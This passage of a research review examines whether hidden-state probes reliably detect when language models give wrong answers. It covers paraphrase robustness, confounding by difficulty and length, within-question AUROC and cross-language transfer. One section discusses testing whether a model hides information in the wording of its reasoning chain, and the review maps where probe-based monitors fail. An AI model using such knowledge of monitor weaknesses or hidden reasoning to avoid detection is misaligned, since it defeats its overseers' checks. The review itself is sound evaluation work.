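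However, the rewording was very mild. All four templates add words before the answer and leave the answer intact, so the probe still read the same final token after the same phrase. The test can't support Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the probe detects correctness and not the style of the answer, because correct and wrong answers received the same openings. If the correct answers in TruthfulQA tend to be more cautious, for example, they are still more cautious when "Simply put," is added before them.

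They also found that, in the part of the hidden states that best separates correct from wrong answers, the variance between correct and wrong answers was about 17 times the variance between versions of one answer. A large ratio is partly expected, since they chose this part because it separates the two groups well. Similarly, a case study in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that synonyms for a correct answer changed the model's predictions little at any layer, while wrong answers produced clear gaps. The case study does not test a probe on held-out data.

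Whether the answer is the model's own seems to matter far more than such small changes in wording. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the same kind of detector scored 0.957 on supplied answers but 0.688 on answers that Qwen2-7B had chosen itself, so only 41% of the above-chance signal survived. The model's own mistakes are probably harder to detect because they are answers it found plausible, whereas supplied wrong answers include many it would never choose. Cho and colleagues also had the model write free-form answers to 300 TruthfulQA questions, but their two automatic judges disagreed too often about which answers were correct to give a reliable AUROC.

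### Statements in unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, made much bigger changes. They took true and false statements from four datasets, some of which they built by joining a multiple-choice question to one of its answers. They added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the meaning and so is not a paraphrase.

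They measured how unfamiliar the wording was to each model by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

Less predictable text has higher perplexity. If a model gives every token in a statement a probability of 1/20, the statement's perplexity is 20. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, Haller and colleagues confirmed that statements with higher perplexity resembled the training data less.

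With Llama-3.1-8B, probes on simple factual statements started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose, for both a linear probe and a small neural network. It fell even more steeply when the researchers asked the model whether each statement was true. The AUROC declined on all four datasets, most steeply on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The decline remained even among the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in its benchmark test.

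The paper summarizes each decline as a "standardized" slope, such as −1.76 for MMLU. In a regression with one predictor, a slope with both variables standardized can't go below −1, so these slopes must be on some other scale. They are more useful for comparing datasets than for estimating how much AUROC falls with a given change in wording.

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each kind of altered text and tested it on text altered in the same way. This shows whether true and false statements remain separable in the new style. A held-out-wording test would instead check whether a probe trained on ordinary wording still works on the altered text. If the old probe fails but a new one succeeds, the signal is still there, in another direction. If the new probe fails too, the signal has weakened, or at least a probe of that kind can no longer detect it.

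They conclude that the models' knowledge is tied to familiar wording. There is a simpler explanation for some of the changes. Enough typos in a name or date can remove the information that makes a statement true or false, and a machine translation can be wrong. Neither would show much about how the model stores the fact. But these errors can't easily explain a decline with Yoda-style word order, which keeps all the words.

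### Rewording the question

In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-30B rephrase questions, including ones that require a chain of reasoning, and measured how much the performance of several detectors changed. The detectors predicted whether a model could answer a question, not whether a particular chain was correct. For GSM8K, the researchers sampled five chains per question and called the question answerable if at least 60% were right and unanswerable if at most 40% were.

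GRADE is a probe that uses gradients, which show how the model's weights would have to change to make an output more likely or a prediction more certain. At each layer, it estimates how many independent directions the gradient occupies and divides this by the same estimate for the hidden states. A small neural network makes a prediction from these ratios. One version works before the model answers and another works after. Wang and colleagues compared both with Align-P, an existing probe that reads hidden states before the model answers.

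| Questions | Align-P, change in AUROC (%) | GRADE before answering (%) | GRADE after answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| MATH (maths) | 42.0 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| MMLU (exams) | 27.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step trivia) | 5.9 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 17.3 | 10.1 | 4.7 |

The hidden-state probe lost little on GSM8K but apparently a lot on MATH. The table reports each change as a percentage of the original AUROC, not of its margin above chance. It doesn't give the direction of the changes, although Wang and colleagues call the large ones on MMLU and MATH drops. Their main results give Align-P's original scores for three models but don't make clear which model the rewording test used. If all the changes were drops from one of those scores, Align-P kept 91% to 94% of its above-chance signal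 on GSM8K, 88% to 90% on Natural Questions, 82% to 86% on HotpotQA and 54% to 58% on TriviaQA.

The same calculation makes no sense for the two largest changes. On MMLU, Align-P's original AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.53, so it had almost no signal to lose. On MATH, it was between 0.61 and 0.80, and a 42% drop would leave it between 0.35 and 0.46, which is below chance. Wang and colleagues do not explain why rewording would reverse the probe's ranking. The 42% drop is therefore poor evidence of how much a correctness signal depends on wording.

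Wang and colleagues kept only question pairs where rewording did not change whether the model answered correctly. This ensures that a change in AUROC doesn't come from a change in labels, but it also removes the questions where wording matters most, which a monitor would have to handle in practice.

The results of the three experiments are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Cho and colleagues added common phrases in front of an unchanged answer, and the probe's performance barely fell. Haller and colleagues altered the statements themselves, often into text that the models would rarely have seen, and even retrained probes did worse. The GRADE experiment used questions reworded throughout in ordinary English, and the results varied by dataset. It would be reasonable to expect small losses from natural paraphrases and larger ones from unusual text. None of the experiments probed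 the hidden states of a long reasoning chain. Those states might depend less on the question's wording, because thousands of tokens follow it, or more, because rewording the question can change the whole chain.

### Why a new wording needs a new chain and a new label

A model may answer a reworded question differently. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, measured this with about 600 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered questions that the other had reworded, with the answer options unchanged. On the easier set, accuracy fell from 90% to 84% for Qwen and from 84% to 74% for Mistral. On the harder set, it fell from 89% to 83% for Qwen and from 75% to 69% for Mistral.

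At least 6% to 10% of the outcomes must therefore have changed. The true share is higher because some answers went from wrong to right. For instance, if 12% of answers became wrong and 3% became right, accuracy would drop by 9 points but 15% of the labels would change. But some of the paraphrases added or omitted information, so wording alone doesn't explain every change. The models also ran at reduced numerical precision and without a reasoning chain, and a model that reasons at length might be more consistent.

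*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* provides some evidence from maths problems. Two versions of Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K questions and their rewordings under three kinds of prompt, one of which told them not to reason. Excluding eight questions with faulty rewordings, the reasoning version gave the same answer to the original and the rewording 79% of the time, and the ordinary version did so 85% of the time. Some of the answers that changed were wrong both times, so their correctness label stayed the same.

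A researcher who reuses the original labels will therefore get some of them wrong. Suppose that correct and wrong chains are equally common, and that a share *e* of the labels in each group is out of date, regardless of the probe's score. Then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(true AUROC − 0.5)

With *e* = 0.08, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.85 would appear to score 0.79 and to have lost 16% of its signal, even if the new wording had no effect on it. In practice, outcomes probably change most often on questions that the model solves about half the time. A probe tends to give these questions middling scores, so the error would be smaller than the formula predicts.

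If a test rewords questions from the training set but reuses their old labels, a probe can get a perfect score by identifying each question and repeating its label. If the model makes a new mistake on the reworded question, a probe that correctly detects it would be marked wrong.

To avoid this, the researcher has to run the model on each new wording, save the hidden states of the new chain and check its answer. Placing the old chain after the new question isn't enough, because the model might never have written that chain in response. If chains are sampled at random, two attempts at the same wording can also reach different answers, so the researcher needs several chains per wording to separate the effect of the wording from this variation.

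### Faulty paraphrases

*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* audits machine-written paraphrases. The ordinary version of Qwen3-4B wrote two paraphrases of each of 200 questions, 50 from each of four sets, with instructions to preserve every number and the correct answer.

For 138 of the 200 questions (69%), the two rewordings were identical to each other, and for simple arithmetic questions the share was 96%. So the 400 paraphrases contained at most 262 different texts. A paraphrase-grouped split keeps the copies together, but a researcher who counts them as separate wordings will overestimate how much variety the test covers. The problem is worse for a held-out-wording test, because if the probe trained on one rewording of each question and was tested on the other, 69% of the test questions would appear word for word in the training data. A model that always picks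 the most likely token would also produce the same chain and the same hidden states for both copies.

Rewording apparently left eight of the 50 GSM8K questions unchanged, since, according to the paper, the answers to their reworded versions had to match the original answers. These eight would cause the same problem in a test that trains on the original questions and holds out the rewordings.

In 13 of the 400 paraphrases (3.25%), the numbers differed from those in the original. The audit found that the quantities were still equivalent, as when "a decade" became 10 years, so the answer key remained valid. But some rewordings did part of the calculation. In one original, a person has five pen pals and stops writing to two of them, while the rewording refers to "the remaining 3". The model no longer has to subtract, so the question is easier, and a correct answer is weaker evidence that the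 model could solve the original. The two versions still belong in one group, but each needs its own correctness label.

Another six paraphrases (1.5%) stopped mid-sentence, all on GSM8K, where the questions were longest. A truncated question may be impossible to answer. If the researcher reruns the model and labels the new chain as wrong, a probe can score well by detecting the truncation. If the researcher keeps the old label, a chain that fails may count as correct. Grouping prevents neither error, so it's best to remove these paraphrases, along with exact copies, before splitting the data.

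### Rewording the reasoning chain

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) also reworded the chain itself, to test whether a model might hide information in the exact phrasing of its reasoning. On most tasks, the model reached its original answer more often as the rewritten part grew longer. If the model had relied on hidden information, rewriting would have destroyed it, and more rewritten reasoning would not have helped. The meaning of the steps therefore seemed to matter more than their exact wording.

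Newer reasoning models are also fairly robust to rewording, but not completely. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tested nine open-weight models on questions that all nine had originally answered correctly, including 600 maths problems. They stopped each model at five points in its chain, had another model rewrite the reasoning so far, then let the original model continue eight times. The models usually still reached the right answer, but rewriting reduced accuracy more consistently than any of the six other changes the researchers tried, some of which inserted false statements.

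Rewriting also reduced how often the models expressed doubt. About 15% of sentences in ordinary chains expressed doubt about the reasoning, with phrases such as "let me check", compared with about 8% of the sentences that followed a rewrite. After a rewrite, seven of the nine models wrote chains that were 22% to 62% shorter on average, while the other two wrote chains more than three times as long. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that the models continued in the more confident style of the rewritten text and missed errors they would otherwise have caught. They compared 100 rewritten chains with the originals by hand to check that the meaning was the same.

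Both experiments show why a partly rewritten chain needs a new label, although neither used a correctness probe. Rewriting a complete chain and keeping its final answer would avoid that problem. A researcher could run both versions through the model and compare the probe's scores, with the question and outcome held constant. But the model would have written only the original, and the CommonsenseQA results suggest that this difference alone could change the probe's score considerably. A fairer comparison would use two rewritten versions of each chain, so that the model had written neither.

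## How much of the remaining signal is difficulty, length or style?

A grouped split stops a probe from copying the label of a question it has already seen, but it doesn't show which features the probe uses on new questions. A probe may learn that the model usually fails on problems with many conditions. Difficulty generalizes to new questions, so the probe would still score well under even the strictest split. Length and style generalize too, because if wrong chains tend to be longer or more hesitant in the training data, they probably are in the test data as well.

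Difficulty alone can produce scores as high as most published ones. Some signal remains in experiments that control for difficulty, but there is much less evidence for it than the headline scores suggest.

### Pooled and within-question AUROC

Suppose that a model solves half of its questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe gives every chain for an easy question a score of 1 and every chain for a hard question a score of 0. Easy questions then supply 90% of the correct chains, and hard questions supply 90% of the wrong ones. A random pair of one correct and one wrong chain falls into one of four groups:

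| Correct chain answers | Wrong chain answers | Share of pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| An easy question | A hard question | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1 |
| An easy question | An easy question | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.5 (tie) |
| A hard question | A hard question | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 (tie) |
| A hard question | An easy question | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0 |

The AUROC is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.90. But the probe gives every attempt at a question the same score, so its scores can't separate correct from wrong attempts at the same question.

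The 0.90 is a pooled AUROC. If s⁺ is the score of a random correct chain and s⁻ the score of a random wrong one, both drawn from all questions together, then

pooled AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

The within-question AUROC uses the same formula but draws both chains from the same question. In the example it is exactly 0.5. Questions that the model always or never solves supply no pairs, so they are excluded. The average over the remaining questions can weight every question equally or every pair equally. Weighting pairs equally gives more weight to questions with a more even mix of correct and incorrect chains. With ten attempts per question, a question solved five times supplies 25 pairs, while one solved nine times supplies only 9.

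Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, and *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) both break the pooled score into two parts:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

Here λ is the share of pairs whose two chains answer the same question, with every pair counted equally. This share is usually tiny. If the example has 200 questions with ten attempts each, only 1,800 of the million pairs come from the same question. A probe that ranked all of those pairs perfectly instead of at chance, with every other comparison unchanged, would raise the pooled AUROC by 0.0009.

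*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* measured this effect for signals of a model's certainty about its next token, without using probes. One of them, the logit gap, had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but only 0.583 within questions. On average, 99% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC came from two different questions.

Which measure matters depends on what the score is for.

| Use | What the score has to rank | Measure needed |
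|---|---|---|
| Send some questions to a stronger model | Questions | Pooled |
| Choose which answers a person should check | Chains for different questions | Pooled |
| Pick the best of several attempts | Chains for one question | Within-question |
| Abandon a failing attempt and start again | Chains for one question | Within-question |

To show that hidden states reflect a mistake in a particular chain, a study also needs to compare correct and incorrect chains for the same question. This comparison rules out question difficulty as an explanation, but not length or style, because two attempts at one question can differ in both.

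### How far difficulty alone can go

If a model's success rates on different questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, ranking chains by their question's success rate gives a pooled AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. Bulut found that a difficulty estimate that used nothing from the chain itself reached 0.873 on about 192,000 chains from DeepSeek-R1.

One simple estimate of difficulty is the share of the model's other attempts at the question that succeeded. This excludes the label being predicted, but it ranks every wrong attempt at a question above every correct one. If six of ten attempts are correct, each correct attempt has five successes among the other nine, while each wrong attempt has six. The estimate's within-question AUROC is therefore 0, which is an artifact of the calculation.

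Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that predicts success early in the chain, apparently the one from *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*. It reads hidden states at ten points, starting at the fourth token. At that token, its AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across questions but 0.496 within questions. Its within-question performance was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points. Bulut then tried a probe aimed at differences between attempts at the same question. It found a small average signal, which came mostly from three questions that the model rarely got wrong.

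In a separate test, Bulut fixed the method and the criterion for success before looking at the results. Two small models attempted MATH problems, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per attempt. A baseline that used only the problem's rated difficulty, its topic, five simple statistics of its text and which model was answering had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measures of the first 512 tokens, including the model's uncertainty and the geometry of its hidden states, raised this to 0.85.

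The 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so the test could not distinguish a useful improvement from none. It used only 17 held-out problems, and the fifteen summaries it relied on discard most of the information in a hidden state. The rebuilt probe is stronger evidence against early within-question signals than this test. Neither experiment covered the intermediate or final answers of a long chain, and Bulut acknowledges that the result may differ there.

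*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction (2026)* reports a similar gap for AI agents. A predictor given each task's difficulty but no information about the current run had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5. Predictors that used the run scored 0.73 to 0.75 when pooled, but only 0.50 to 0.54 within tasks. These results show how pooled AUROC can mislead, but they don't measure how much within-question signal hidden states hold, because the predictors were for agents rather than hidden-state probes on reasoning chains.

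### A prediction before the first token

*Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested how well a probe could predict from the prompt alone whether a model's code would be correct. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote one program for each of 444 programming problems, and unit tests determined whether each program was correct. A logistic probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

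Harder programming problems tend to have longer descriptions, so Di Cicco needed to separate the probe's signal from prompt length. The method was residualization, which removes the part of a hidden state that a named variable can predict. For each of the 2,560 numbers h_j in the hidden state, a regression fits a line to the prompt's length *L* in tokens:

h_j = a_j + b_j L + r_j

The first two terms are the prediction from length, and r_j is the residual. A new probe then trains on the residuals alone. Di Cicco fitted the lines on the training problems only and applied them unchanged to the test problems.

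| Input to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.931 |
| Hidden state after removing prompt length | 0.911 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.754 |

The probe does much better than length alone and loses little when length is removed.

Di Cicco also tried three nonlinear models on prompt length, and none beat 0.754, so length can't explain the probe's score. Difficulty still can, because a problem's topic and constraints also indicate how hard it is, and that information can remain in the hidden state after the regression removes length. The problems came in easy, medium and hard tiers, but the comparison doesn't include a baseline that uses the tier.

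The limit on output length could also explain some of the signal. The paper's counts imply that about 374 of the 444 first attempts failed, and 138 of those reached the 768-token limit. The probe could therefore be partly predicting that the program will be too long or that the model will get stuck repeating itself. Di Cicco removed these cases from a later analysis but not from this one.

The data contain only one program per problem, so there are no within-question pairs and λ is zero. More programs per problem wouldn't have helped, because a probe on the prompt gives every program for the same problem the same score.

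Such a score can still be useful. It can show that the model's chance of success is easy to extract from its processing of the prompt, and a system could use this to send hard problems elsewhere. It can't show that the model has detected a mistake, because the model hasn't made one yet. The same caution applies to scores from the first few tokens or, as with Yuan and colleagues, the first step. Attempts at the same question can differ by then, but a pooled score doesn't show how much of the prediction comes from those differences.

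### What residualization removes

Residualization can also overturn a result. Di Cicco gave the model a second try at 236 problems after a failed first attempt, with the failed code and the error message in the new prompt. The hidden state changed from the first prompt to the second, and the average change was different for repairs that later succeeded than for repairs that failed. The difference between the two averages was 9.76 units long, compared with an average of 3.64 with shuffled labels. It also pointed in a similar direction in separate halves of the data.

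Di Cicco then regressed out three facts about the repair prompt that differed between the two groups, and almost all of the difference disappeared. Di Cicco concludes that the direction reflected the context of the repair rather than the model's understanding of it. This is a sensible reading, but the regression can't prove it, because if those facts also affect how well the model understands the error, regressing them out also removes some of the signal that reflects understanding.

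The problem is most extreme when the variable to be removed is the same as the label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied whether Qwen3-14B represents different kinds of reasoning differently. They took 250 questions from each of three datasets and labeled all questions from the first deductive, the second inductive and the third abductive (finding the best explanation for an observation). A linear probe at layer 32, trained to predict the kind of reasoning rather than its correctness, identified the label with 100% accuracy.

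But the datasets also differed in vocabulary, subject matter and layout. An identical probe could identify the source dataset with 100% accuracy, which was inevitable because the two labels were the same. When Sahoo and colleagues regressed out the source, the number of answer options and response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the whole separation came from the task format.

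The experiment shows that perfect accuracy was not evidence of separate kinds of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model lacked them. Since every deductive question came from one source, regressing out the source also removed any average difference between deductive and other questions, whether it came from format or reasoning. A linear probe would have fallen to about chance in either case. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need several kinds of questions from the same source.

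Other tests in the paper support the same conclusion, but less decisively. Sahoo and colleagues matched the model's written reasoning to descriptions of the three kinds, and only 42.5% of the matches agreed with the label. Pushing hidden states from one group towards another did not work clearly better than pushing them in random directions (p = 0.286).

A correctness probe can benefit from the same confound. Qwen3-14B answered 73.2%, 93.6% and 91.2% of the questions in the three datasets correctly, so a predictor given only the dataset's name would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.69 for correctness. Mixing easy and hard datasets therefore makes a correctness probe look better, even with a paraphrase-grouped split.

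Residualization is also limited to the variables researchers measure, so an imperfect difficulty rating leaves some difficulty behind. Linear regression removes only linear relationships, so if the model fails mainly on very short or very long chains, regressing out length may leave that pattern almost untouched. Researchers can residualize the probe's score instead of the hidden states, as Subhnil and colleagues did. The residual score is easier to interpret because the probe can't adapt to the correction by learning from whatever remains.

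### Comparing a probe with a surface baseline

Researchers can train a surface baseline on visible features, a probe on hidden states, and a third predictor on both. If the third predictor beats the baseline on new questions, the hidden states contribute something that the visible features don't. All three need the same training and test questions, and the baseline needs as much tuning as the probe.

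*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compares surface features with hidden states on GSM8K. Three measures of length had an AUROC of 0.687, and three measures of the model's confidence in its tokens had 0.569. Together, these six surface features reached 0.731, slightly below the 0.745 of the hidden states alone. Adding the hidden states to them raised the AUROC to 0.797, a gain of 0.066 (interval 0.021 to 0.112).

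However, Kirin later found that many answers were marked wrong only because the model had run out of tokens. On a fresh set of problems, 60.6% of answers were correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were correct. The labels in the original test therefore partly recorded whether the model finished within the token limit, which helps explain why length predicted them so well. The test also cut off some answers at the point where the reference number first appeared, so the amount of text the probe read could depend on the label.

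On synthetic logic puzzles, the hidden states improved on a baseline of length and confidence by 0.111 over 680 questions and by 0.095 over 599 new ones. Kirin then added two measures related to difficulty to the baseline: the number of steps in the shortest proof and the length of the prompt. The gain barely changed on the first set (0.106) but fell to 0.032 on the second, with an interval that included zero. Both sets came from the same generator, so even a careful comparison on hundreds of questions can leave the contribution of difficulty unclear.

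A weak baseline makes hidden states seem to hold information that the text lacks, even when the text contains it too. Kirin fine-tuned a language model to predict correctness from the first 48 tokens of the puzzle answers. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the probe across questions, and on the second set of puzzles it also did about as well within questions. A short probe on existing hidden states may still take much less compute to run, but its score is poor evidence that the hidden states contain information missing from the text.

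Style needs its own controls because chains of the same length can still be written differently. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* trains a probe on four kinds of planted error and tests it on a fifth. A probe that has learned only the wording typical of the first four should fail on the fifth.

### When the model is fooled

A correctness probe could also be detecting how the model rates an answer rather than whether the answer is correct. The two usually agree, so a test can separate them only on answers that the model rates wrongly, whether it or someone else wrote them.

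Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) created such cases in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* by planting flaws in solutions to maths problems while keeping the right final answer. They removed a necessary step, shuffled the steps, deleted a premise from the question or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine leading models then graded the solutions. The best caught 83% of the flawed ones and the worst caught 25%, although all nine solved at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves.

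For their probes, the researchers used four open-weight models and sorted the solutions into three groups:

| Group | Reasoning | Model's verdict | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Valid | Valid | Training and test |
| B | Flawed | Valid | Test only |
| C | Flawed | Flawed | Training and test |

The probe read the hidden state at the end of the solution, before the model began to grade it. With GPT-oss-20B, it distinguished valid from flawed reasoning in new solutions from groups A and C with about 89% accuracy. On group B, where the flaw had fooled the model, accuracy was below 50%, and it was also at or below chance for the three Qwen3 models.

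Sun and colleagues conclude from the low score on group B that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of flawed reasoning, but a probe that learned only the model's verdict would also score low there, because the verdict and the truth disagree in that group by design. They always agree in groups A and C, so this probe would do as well on those groups as one that learned the truth. The low score therefore can't show whether the hidden states also contain information about the flaw.

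The researchers tested this by training another probe on all three groups. They report that it still performed near chance on group B and conclude that a linear probe can't separate those solutions from valid ones, but their breakdown by type of flaw suggests otherwise. A probe trained on all groups classified 84% of the shuffled solutions as flawed, compared with 22.8% for GPT-oss-20B. If both figures describe the same solutions, the probe must have caught at least 79% of the ones the model missed. For solutions with a missing step, the probe was right 56.9% of the time and the model 41.1%.

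The hidden states for the shuffled solutions may reflect that the argument doesn't follow, or they may reflect only an odd style, such as putting the conclusion in the first sentence. The model also didn't write these solutions, and all of them had correct answers, so the result doesn't directly measure how well a probe detects failure in a model's own reasoning chain.

### Mistakes that the model repeats

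Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) study the model's own mistakes in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call an error self-consistent if the model repeats the wrong answer, in the same or equivalent words, in all 15 further samples, and inconsistent otherwise. Their questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, and the answers were short facts rather than reasoning chains.

For each kind of error, the researchers built a dataset with equal numbers of wrong answers and paired them with the same number of correct ones. They trained and tested a small neural-network probe on each dataset. These are the scores on SciQ:

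| Model | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Self-consistent errors, with a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.925 | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.889 | 0.825 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.858 | 0.747 | 0.812 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.865 | 0.773 | 0.855 |

Across both sets of questions, the AUROC was 0.06 to 0.14 lower on self-consistent errors. A method that measures disagreement among samples scored far lower, between 0.36 and 0.54, which is almost inevitable because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agree.

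The probe's decline suggests that part of its usual score comes from the model's uncertainty, which tends to be high on difficult questions. But its score of 0.75 to 0.86 is still well above chance on errors the model makes every time. As Wang found with repeated answers about company reports, hidden states can carry information that agreement among samples does not capture. Because there was only one answer per question, the probe might still have detected the kinds of question that attract popular misconceptions.

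Tan and colleagues' remedy is to show the question and answer to a second model, train a probe on that model's hidden states, and combine the two scores:

combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score

This λ is a weight chosen on validation data, not the share of pairs above. The method works if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. On questions where Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer, five other models made the same self-consistent error 5% to 29% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

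The improvement may come largely from using a better model. Tan and colleagues reported in an earlier version that, for Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 0.874, and adding Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states raised this only to 0.879. When Qwen2.5-72B was the second model, the best weight on it was 1, so Qwen2.5-7B's states contributed nothing. But smaller models also helped. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.813 alone, below the original probe's 0.825, but the two together reached 0.845. Probes on different models apparently make partly different mistakes, even when the second model is weaker.

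### How far the sceptical case reaches

Mathematically, a high pooled AUROC can't establish that a probe distinguishes correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. The hidden states may still contain that information, and the probe may already be using it.

Training a probe on many questions may not teach it the subtler differences between attempts at the same question, because separating easy questions from hard ones removes most of the training loss and the data is limited. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift? (2026)* describes an alternative that subtracts the hidden state of a failing program from that of a passing program for the same problem, or the reverse. This cancels anything the two states share, including the problem's difficulty. The method then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Length and style don't cancel, because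 the two programs can differ in both.

Some evidence suggests that probes detect more than difficulty. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) reports that ranking several programs by a hidden-state direction associated with correctness improved the choice among them, which a pure difficulty score could not do. It does not establish whether the direction reflects the program's logic or superficial patterns. Kirin's early probe also beat chance at ranking two answers to the same question on one set of logic puzzles, but this signal was strongest when the wrong answer would appear sooner than the correct one. The probe may have partly detected how soon the model would answer, which helps predict success but is closer to pace than to the validity of a step.

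For many purposes, a difficulty signal is good enough. In the example with easy and hard questions, half of all answers are wrong. A person who can check only half of the answers would find 50% of the errors by choosing at random, but 90% by checking the hard questions. A system that answered only the easy questions would be right 90% of the time instead of 50%. With real hidden states, Kirin's probe raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points among the 70% of finished answers it accepted.

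The same signal cannot help choose among ten attempts at one question. It also depends on the mix of questions. If the system in the example receives only hard questions, the probe gives every chain the same score and its AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.50, even though the model and the probe are unchanged.

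## Does a probe carry over to other tasks and kinds of error?

New questions from the same dataset are a fairly easy test for a probe. They cover the same topics as the training questions and ask for answers in the same format, and the model gets a similar share of them right. On another task, all of this can change at once. A new topic may lack the cues that indicated difficulty, and a new format may put different words at the end of the chain, where most probes take their hidden states. The model may also succeed less often, or make kinds of mistakes that were absent from the training data.

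In published tests, probes applied to a new task or kind of error lose anywhere from almost none to nearly all of their signal. This loss is often much larger than the gap between row-level and question-grouped splits on a single dataset.

### Ranking and cutoffs can fail separately

Suppose a cutoff on the probe's score accepts 80% of a model's correct chains and 20% of its wrong ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, 94% of the accepted chains are correct (0.64/0.68). Suppose the probe is then applied to harder questions, which the model gets right only 30% of the time. If the score distributions for correct and wrong chains stay the same, the AUROC doesn't change, but only 63% of the accepted chains are correct (0.24/0.38).

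Under the same assumption, a researcher can correct calibrated probabilities with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

The odds are p/(1 − p), and the base odds use the model's overall success rate. A chain that scored 0.85 had odds of 5.67. When the success rate falls from 80% to 30%, the correction multiplies those odds by 0.107, which gives odds of 0.61 and a probability of 0.38. A rule that stops a model once an answer scores 0.85, like the one Zhang and colleagues simulated, would then accept some answers that are probably wrong. The correction requires only an estimate of the new success rate, but it fails if the new task also changes the distribution of probe scores among correct or wrong chains.

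The opposite failure is harder to notice. If the new questions are easy, nearly every accepted chain is correct, so the cutoff seems to work even when the probe ranks chains no better than chance.

### New programming languages

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* tests transfer on programs rather than reasoning chains. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote up to ten programs per problem. The researchers then showed each model a problem with one of its own programs and asked whether the program was correct, Yes or No. The probe used the hidden state at the last token before the answer. gpt-oss-20b normally reasons first, but the researchers made it answer immediately.

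The predictors were trained for two targets, program correctness (whether the program passes its tests) and verdict correctness (whether the model's Yes or No is right). For example, when a model rejects a broken program, its verdict is correct even though the program isn't.

The language test used 454 programming-contest problems with solutions in Python, C++ and Java. Each problem was on the same side of the train-test split in all three languages, so a probe trained on Python programs had never seen the C++ test problems in any language. This is close to a paraphrase-grouped split, with different programming languages in place of different wordings.

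The simplest predictor, confidence, is the probability the model gives to its answer, and it needs no correctness labels. Two others rely on a search for the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. The researchers took the hidden state h(b) from one program and replaced part of it with the corresponding part of h(s), from another program:

h_new = h(b) + RRᵀ(h(s) − h(b))

The six columns of *R* are perpendicular and have length 1, so multiplying *h* by RRᵀ keeps only the part of *h* that lies along them. Training adjusts *R* until the swap makes the model give the second program's verdict. The value probe is a logistic regression on the six numbers Rᵀh. Counterfactual simulation copies a program's six numbers into 16 other runs and measures how strongly this shifts the model's output toward that program's verdict.

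| Model and predictor | Program, same language | Program, new language | Verdict, same language | Verdict, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-Coder, ordinary probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-Coder, value probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-Coder, counterfactual simulation | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.759 | 0.728 |
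| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss, ordinary probe | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.846 | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| gpt-oss, counterfactual simulation | 0.820 | 0.710 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

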